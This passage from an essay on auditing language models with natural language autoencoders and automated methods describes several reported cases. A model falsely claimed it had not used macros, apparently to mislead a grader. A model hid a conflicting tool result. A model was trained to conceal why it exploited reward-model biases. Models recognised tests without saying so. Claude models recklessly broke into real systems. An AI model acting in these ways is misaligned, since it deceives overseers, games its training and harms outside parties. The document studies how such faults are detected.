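Researchers explained all three faults after testers had described them, and used those descriptions to decide where to look. Wang's team chose latents by their effect on prompts already known to bring out misalignment. Arditi's team compared requests that models refuse with requests they answer, and Ferrando's team sorted names by whether the model got the facts right. Someone who had never heard of these faults would have had no reason to make those comparisons. This does not make the explanations false, but it is a good reason to doubt that the same methods would have found the faults first. That matters to developers because a new model may have faults that no test covers.

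### What made the persona case easy

Wang and colleagues raise this objection to their own work. The misbehaviour was already known, another model could grade it reliably, and they had a set of prompts that produced it. The fine-tuning was also brief, so one autoencoder could describe the model before and after. Longer training might have required other tools, such as crosscoders, which can learn a shared dictionary for several models. Because the training data was narrow and the misbehaviour prominent, the responsible change was likely to be among the largest changes in the model.

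The ranking that used only the fine-tuning data was a partial answer. It still put the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents in the top 100. Other latents ranked much lower, with those for scathing reviews and understatement at 316th and 322nd, and the one for "what not to do" at 795th.

The published ranks, though, are averages over nine datasets that the team knew to be bad, whereas an auditor would usually have one dataset of unknown quality. The team also leave open how to identify which latents affect behaviour without knowing what to score, and whether the latents could help someone write a test that reveals the fault. The early warning from latent #10 also relied on prior knowledge, because the team had selected that latent using known misalignment.

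### Turning activations into sentences

An auditor without a hypothesis needs a tool that suggests one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe such a tool, which they developed at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the team measures as

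variation explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs they tested reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This keeps the descriptions readable, but the team had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, so some of its guesses may have carried over into the descriptions. The two models do not seem to have developed a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions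 only slightly worse.

Some NLA descriptions contain made-up details. In a description of a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The team therefore looks for repeated themes in the descriptions and checks important findings in other ways. These results cover only claims about the text. Claims about a model's reasoning could be wrong more often, and they can't be checked by reading the text.

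### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations that each ended in a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

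The model seemed to treat the user as really a native Russian speaker. This led the team to suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such data. The finding is useful, but the fault was already visible in the users' prompts and the model's answers. A developer could have searched the training data for English prompts with answers in other languages without reading any activations, although the NLA gave a reason to do so.

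Automated behavioural auditing, in which another model tests the target in many conversations, revealed a second fault. Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's surprising result without telling the user. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which the team interprets as the model noticing the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features influence an answer, also showed that the earlier result influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

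The cause of the fault affects how worried a developer should be, because a model that plans to mislead its users needs a different remedy from one that relies too heavily on its own arithmetic. But the NLA helped explain a fault that behavioural testing had found.

The case of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, is closer to a discovery. During training, it was told to write a script without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model had written nothing about doing so. A careful reader of the script could have spotted the false line, but not the apparent reason for it.

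To test whether such descriptions reflect something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the NLA's description so that even numbers carried a penalty, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did under steering with a random direction. The edit did not tell the model to answer with an odd number, so the steering probably changed something about the reward. The behaviour was brittle, though, and the experiment did not appear to work through Anthropic's public interface.

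### Suspicions that the model did not write down

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers had usually measured this recognition by looking for passages where the model wrote that it might be in a test. With NLAs, they could also look for signs that the model had recognised a test but not mentioned it in writing.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used an NLA to describe Opus 4.6's activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript, and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation. By this measure, 16% of transcripts showed awareness in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while programming, though the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

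The comparison with real conversations is important because one false alarm among 50 tokens is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of transcripts. It flagged two of 50 programming sessions by Anthropic's staff, both because the staff were designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of these ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

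The team also steered the model towards and away from a direction that represents being tested, and the NLA's readings rose and fell as expected. When the team rewrote prompts to seem more realistic, the readings fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These are among the best results for internal methods, because the models' answers had revealed no awareness in several of the tests. But the researchers were looking for evaluation awareness, a known problem that earlier models had written about, and found it where nobody had been able to see it. The readings also don't reliably measure how often it occurs. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model wrote about being tested, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long transcript.

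The team did not compare NLAs with the simplest behavioural alternative, asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. They prefer NLAs because a model that rereads the conversation may notice clues it had missed before, and because a deceptive model may lie. Both reasons are sensible, but neither shows how much worse asking the model would work. The team also accepts that linear probes might work as well.

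### An auditing game

The best way to test whether investigators can find hidden problems is to give them a model trained to conceal one. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to behave in dozens of odd ways, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. All the behaviours had the same cause. Anthropic first trained the model on documents about an invented research paper that listed 52 faulty preferences of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them.

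The investigator, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report showed that the target knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

| Investigator's tools, without training data | Found the cause |
|---|---|
| With an NLA | 12–15% |
| Without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools | Under 3% |

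In a typical successful investigation, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the answer and found the behaviour described as a known bias of reward models. The agent still failed at least 85% of the time. If repeated investigations were independent, 20 attempts at a 13% success rate would have a 94% chance of finding the cause at least once. At a 3% success rate, the chance would be at most 46%. An auditor would still have to tell the correct report from the wrong ones.

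Some of the choices benefited from hindsight. Fraser-Taliente's team trained the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier researchers had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the network described individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The agent also knew that the model was misaligned, so it only had to find the cause.

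The team had not trained the NLA on the documents about the invented paper, but it started as a copy of a model trained on them. This setup is fair because real auditors could do the same. It may also explain why the sparse autoencoder did not help, since it was trained on the same general data but did not start from such a copy. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the common cause. In earlier experiments, sparse autoencoders had helped only when researchers trained them on the incriminating documents.

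The NLA gave no benefit when the agent could search only the pre-training documents, because the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the documents about the invented paper almost immediately. When the agent could also search the data from later training, it tended to look there instead, and the NLA did help. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found in any setting. It mainly helped the agent connect those behaviours to their cause.

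An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so the team considers it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Developers have to choose where to look, which again makes them more likely to find problems they already suspect.

A November 2026 study of neurons used models' weights to find behaviours that had been trained into them. Its detectors usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Classifiers are therefore usually the better choice for known behaviours, but they can't be trained to detect a behaviour nobody has noticed, because nobody can label examples of it.

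### Ten faults reduced by trial and error

Researchers may not need to understand a fault once they have a good test for it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, that worked on ten faults in small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

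For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that barely improved one of them scored poorly overall. For example, closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would give a score of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%.

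| Fault | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistake) | 26% |

The hallucination tests measured claims that a supplied document does not support, so they have little to do with unfamiliar names. All ten of the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Ideas from 28 experienced researchers did worse than the agents' ideas on every fault the researchers worked on. On deception, the researchers closed 20% of the gap, according to Anthropic. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not revise it after seeing results, so the comparison was not equal.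 The agents' methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them, and the check for lost abilities was too imprecise to reject drops of that size.

At least one winning method used the model's internals. For sycophancy, the agent steered a copy of the model away from a sycophantic direction, then trained the ordinary model to imitate the copy, which closed 26.4% of the gap. The best method closed 18.7% in a run that allowed a similar kind of imitation but no steering, and 4.5% in a run that allowed only standard fine-tuning. Each figure comes from a single run, and in another comparison on the same fault, repeating a run changed the result more than changing the conditions did. The benefit of steering is therefore uncertain, but most of the improvement seems to have come from imitation.

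Of the 1,601 methods proposed for the ten faults, 24% used steering. The jailbreak methods combined safety training with edits to the refusal direction found by Arditi's team. The winning method for deception trained the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure. It used no activations, but it changed only the attention components because earlier research had located factual recall in the MLPs. Some of these methods therefore used interpretability findings as tools or design hints, and benchmark results determined whether they were useful.

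Anthropic's researchers also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using new training data alone. Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one, a behavioural fix with only about 2,400 examples, brought the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

This trial-and-error method depends entirely on good tests. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. The researchers list unknown and rare faults as the first way the approach could fail, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve. Even their more open-ended audit, in which a model invents new scenarios, starts from a description of the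 fault those scenarios should provoke. Trial and error is therefore a strong alternative to internal methods for repairing known faults, but it helps little in finding new ones.

### Looking for causes after an incident

Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on cases where behaviour alone is least informative. In its December 2026 priorities update, Lindsey describes a shift towards finding the root causes of misbehaviour and monitoring what models do not put into words. One reason is that the models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Google DeepMind's team, which Nanda leads, had turned to practical tasks a year earlier.

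Root-cause work starts with something that has gone wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

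The break-ins had already happened, so the assessment explained a known failure rather than predicting one. A model's written reasoning also may not show what it took its surroundings to be. NLAs could provide evidence about this, as they did for unspoken suspicions of a test, but if a description mentioned a simulation, researchers would still need to check it against how the model behaved when the signs of a simulation changed.
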